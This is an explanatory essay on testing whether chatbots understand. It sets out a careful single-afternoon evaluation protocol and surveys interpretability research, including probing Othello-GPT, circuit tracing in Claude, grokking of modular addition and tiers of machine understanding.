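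### A test for one afternoon

One person can avoid most of these mistakes in an afternoon. Suppose she wants to know whether a chatbot understands jokes well enough to identify what would ruin them.

1. She writes down her criteria before opening the chatbot. She decides what counts as a right answer, what score would convince her that it understands, and what score would convince her that it doesn't.
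2. She makes up ten new jokes and writes two changes to each, one that ruins it and one that leaves it intact. In the fairy-tale joke, changing "dragon" to "wyvern" ruins it, while changing "long" to "endless" does not. She can't use that joke itself, because it is already online.
3. She words the question in two ways, "Does the joke still work?" and "Has the change spoiled the joke?", and asks for a one-sentence reason each time. A chatbot that always says yes will then be right exactly half the time.
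4. She asks every question in a fresh session with memory switched off, using the same app and settings that she normally uses. Ten jokes, two changes and two wordings make 40 sessions.
5. She puts the same 40 questions to a control system that she expects to do badly, such as a small, old model, and gives the jokes to a friend as well. If the old model does as well as the chatbot, the questions probably contain a shortcut. If the friend does badly, the jokes need work.
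6. She copies the replies into a spreadsheet, removes the names of the systems, shuffles the rows and has someone else mark them. To compare the reasons, the marker sees the two systems' replies to the same question side by side and says which is better, then judges the same pairs later in the opposite order.
7. She reports every result, including refusals, jokes she dropped and sessions that went wrong. Anand found that only about a fifth of the papers he checked said whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

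At about a minute each, the 80 sessions take less than an hour and a half. If the chatbot gets 80% of its 40 questions right, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, assuming the answers are independent. But each joke has four questions, and a chatbot that misses the joke may get all four wrong. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same joke, the 40 answers are equivalent to only 16 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 20 points. That is still narrow enough to distinguish the chatbot from one that guesses, but not from one that is right 70% of the time.

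If she has another afternoon, she could run the same questions again, but that would reduce the margin only to about 19 points. Writing ten more jokes and asking about each one once in every version would reduce it to about 14.

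## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

With enough new jokes, the user could measure precisely how often the chatbot spots a change that ruins one. She still would not know how it does so, which matters when she asks about a joke unlike any she tested. Suppose one program has stored the answers to a thousand sums and another can add. Both give the same answers to those sums, and Block's lookup machine applies the same idea to whole conversations. A sum outside the store would tell the two programs apart, but users of a commercial model rarely know what it has stored.

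The doctor with the puzzling case has a similar problem. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a model could score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis while relying heavily on shortcuts. Its record on similar cases would be more useful to her, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she is trying to find out. A good record on unusual patients is still somewhat useful, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that she also needs evidence about the process that produced the answer.

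### Reading, changing and tracing

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers who have the model can record and change any of them. They use three main methods.

Probing tests whether a property can be read from the activations. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player traps the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square. Othello-GPT nearly always produced legal moves, even after an opening that Li's team had kept out of its training data. To find out whether it keeps track of a particular square, a researcher can proceed as follows:

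1. Run the model on many games and record its activations at one layer.
2. Label each record with what is on the square at that moment.
3. Train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations.
4. Test the probe on games it has not seen.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

from the activations $x$, using weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that it learns from the labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property, a positive score means yes. Li's team had little success with linear probes for black and white discs. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complicated probe may work out the answer for itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and linear probes read every square almost perfectly.

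A model may not use all the information that can be read from its activations. Researchers have used probes to find a great deal of information there, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges care in drawing conclusions from its presence. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by intervening on the activations. Li's team changed them to flip the colour of a disc on the model's internal board, while keeping the list of moves the same. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. It matters that the answers changed in the predicted way, because damaging almost any part of a model will change its answers somehow.

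Circuit tracing follows the steps between a prompt and an answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's top answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It might have identified the disease first, or merely associated the words in the prompt with the words in the answer. The tracing took four steps:

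1. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation with units that mostly stay inactive and tend to respond to one concept each. Researchers call such units features.
2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They drew these contributions as a graph and removed the weak links, because the full graph has millions.
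4. They tested the result by intervening on the model itself.

The main path ran from the symptoms through features for preeclampsia to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's top answer became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts, the other diagnosis represented in the graph. This is good evidence that the model identified the disease on the way to its answer. But the evidence covers only one prompt, and the graph only approximates the model's computation. The path links the disease to its symptoms but doesn't show whether the model represents how the disease causes them, which the doctor would also like to know.

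### Telling a rule from a memorised table

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how one small network does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which goes once around the clock and lands on 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

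The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Memorisation could not explain that, so the behavioural test had already ruled out the simplest rival explanation, but the researchers had to look inside the network to find out what it was doing instead.

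They found that it places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi ka/113$. The network represents the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer $c$, roughly as

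$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single circle would barely separate it from its neighbours. With $k = 1$, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2. The answer 21 scores 0.998 on the first circle but only about 1.4 in total, because some of the other circles give it much lower scores.

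Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered it slightly. Blocking the internal signals that carry the five frequencies raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the $\ln 113 \approx 4.7$ expected from guessing among the 113 answers.

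They also used the five frequencies to distinguish memory from calculation during training. Removing these frequencies should disrupt the rotation method but not memorised answers, which do not depend on any particular frequencies.

| Passes through the training sums | Unseen sums | Training sums, without the five frequencies | Performance with only the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | Improves | Poor |
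| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | Gets worse | Begins to improve |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Suddenly improves | Levels off | Keeps improving |

Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the intact network did about as well as before on both sets of sums, although calculation was gradually replacing memory inside it. Anyone who tested it on new sums at that stage would have wrongly concluded that it had no general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains that "noise" from the memorised answers was hampering the method. Further training removed the noise, because the training procedure penalised large parameters and the rotation method worked with smaller ones. The researchers could measure all this only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use.

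### Three kinds of machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each based on a different kind of internal structure.

In conceptual understanding, a feature connects the many ways one thing can appear. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When Anthropic set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

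State-of-the-world understanding adds facts, such as Michael Jordan's connection to basketball, and the ability to track facts that change. Othello-GPT is the main evidence for this tier. Beckmann and Queloz warn against reading too much into it, because Othello has only 64 squares and players can see the whole board. Even in this simple game, the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

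A model with principled understanding uses a procedure to generate many facts instead of storing each one separately, as the network that learned to add by rotation does. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallised" understanding because it is fixed once training ends. Working out a new principle during a conversation is a separate ability, and the addition network is not evidence that models have it.

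The Othello result is a problem for Bender and Koller's argument that patterns among words cannot reveal what the words are about, because the model reconstructed the board from the names of moves alone. But under Othello's rules, the moves fully determine the board, while no text fully determines what an everyday object such as a coconut is.

The highest tier is the hardest to accept as understanding, since a pocket calculator also carries out a general procedure for adding. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the network discovered its procedure during training, whereas engineers built the calculator's procedure into it. Yet a pupil who learns a method from a teacher may understand it as well as one who discovers it. Searle would reject all three tiers because each describes a running program. The evidence also doesn't show whether a model has any experience of understanding. The tiers are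 therefore most useful to people who already think of understanding as an ability and want to know how much of it a model has.

### When several mechanisms work at once

Larger models rarely rely on a single, simple method. Queloz and Beckmann call them "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel to produce each answer. When GPT-2 finishes a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, several components copy "Mary" into the answer. If researchers suppress one, others in later layers take over. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, discouraging each search from reusing connections found earlier. They found several sets with little overlap. So a model may have been using a circuit even if removing it makes no difference.

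Queloz and Beckmann warn against two conclusions that would be reasonable about a person. The first is that a model isn't using a sound method because a known sound circuit is inactive, since another circuit may be doing the same job. The second is that a method is unsound because it includes a crude mechanism. When Claude added 36 and 59, for example, its rough estimate of the total was part of a sound method.

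In other cases, the crude mechanisms override the sound ones. Researchers found a circuit that correctly detects whether an argument is logically valid, but the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd (for example, that all vegetations are institutions), because other mechanisms responded to the content.

A model can also have accurate knowledge and fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but some implied impossible streets, and it got much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in its activations. On detours and unusually long trips, the model represented its position on the map too weakly and could confuse one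 junction with another. This problem needs a different remedy from a missing map, even though both lead to wrong directions.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if "sound circuitry" produces its answer. The circuitry must match the facts and dependencies that matter for the task, activate correctly in that case, and control the answer despite any competing mechanisms. It can consist of several mechanisms and need not be the same every time. They call the circuitry's accuracy and generality the "depth" of the understanding, and how reliably it controls answers its "hold". On this account, the taxi model's understanding had more depth than its mistakes suggested, but a weak hold on unfamiliar trips.

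### Models too large to take apart

Nobody can trace everything that happens inside a leading commercial model. Queloz and Beckmann reply that an assessor needs evidence only about a particular kind of task, and that even partial evidence helps. They propose four questions:

- Does the model contain structure that matches the relevant part of the world?
- Do the cases in question activate it, including unusual ones?
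- Does it control the answer once it is active?
- Over what range of cases, and for which abilities, does all this hold?

For the doctor's model, researchers could check whether features for preeclampsia activate when case notes are worded differently and when they describe rare forms of the disease. They could then suppress those features and see whether the advice changed as expected. If it didn't, they would have to look for backup mechanisms before deciding that the features played no part.

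*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents another tool, the Jacobian lens. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring how the model's activations affect later output, averaged over many contexts. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares these concepts with the small part of brain activity that people can describe. If the comparison holds, it might help explain how Claude could describe the school method of addition while another process produced the answer. The lens might also show that a model represents a disease before naming it, but not that its reasoning about the disease is correct.

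Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or old models and may not apply to larger or newer ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, even for modular addition, changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits. Queloz and Beckmann treat the small models as proof that such structures are possible in larger ones.

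At least one finding from the small network has carried over to a general-purpose model in outline, though not in detail. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes eight months after June. The model doesn't use a circle of twelve months, as they had expected. It turns the question into 8 + 6, adds the numbers with the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 into February. Those neurons use several circles at once, as the small network did, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

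These tools can also give misleading results. Heap and colleagues reported that a common method for finding features also produces interpretable ones in models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare their results with those from control models, just as testers need control questions.

### Why researchers still have to test the answers

Internal evidence can distinguish between explanations that fit the same answers, and it can reveal an ability that wrong answers hide. But researchers work out what a feature represents partly by seeing which texts activate it, and they confirm its role by checking how the answers change. Queloz and Beckmann define sound circuitry partly by whether it would give correct answers across a range of cases, which nobody can establish from a single trace. A trace explains a model's output probabilities in one context,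 so researchers need to test other wordings, hidden instructions and earlier messages separately.

Looking inside the model is especially useful for choosing those tests. Once Eshuijs and colleagues knew that their film-review classifier relied on actors' names, they knew to swap the names. If researchers found that the chatbot judged jokes mainly by whether a phrase sounded odd, the user would know to write spoiled jokes that read smoothly and good jokes that sound strange.
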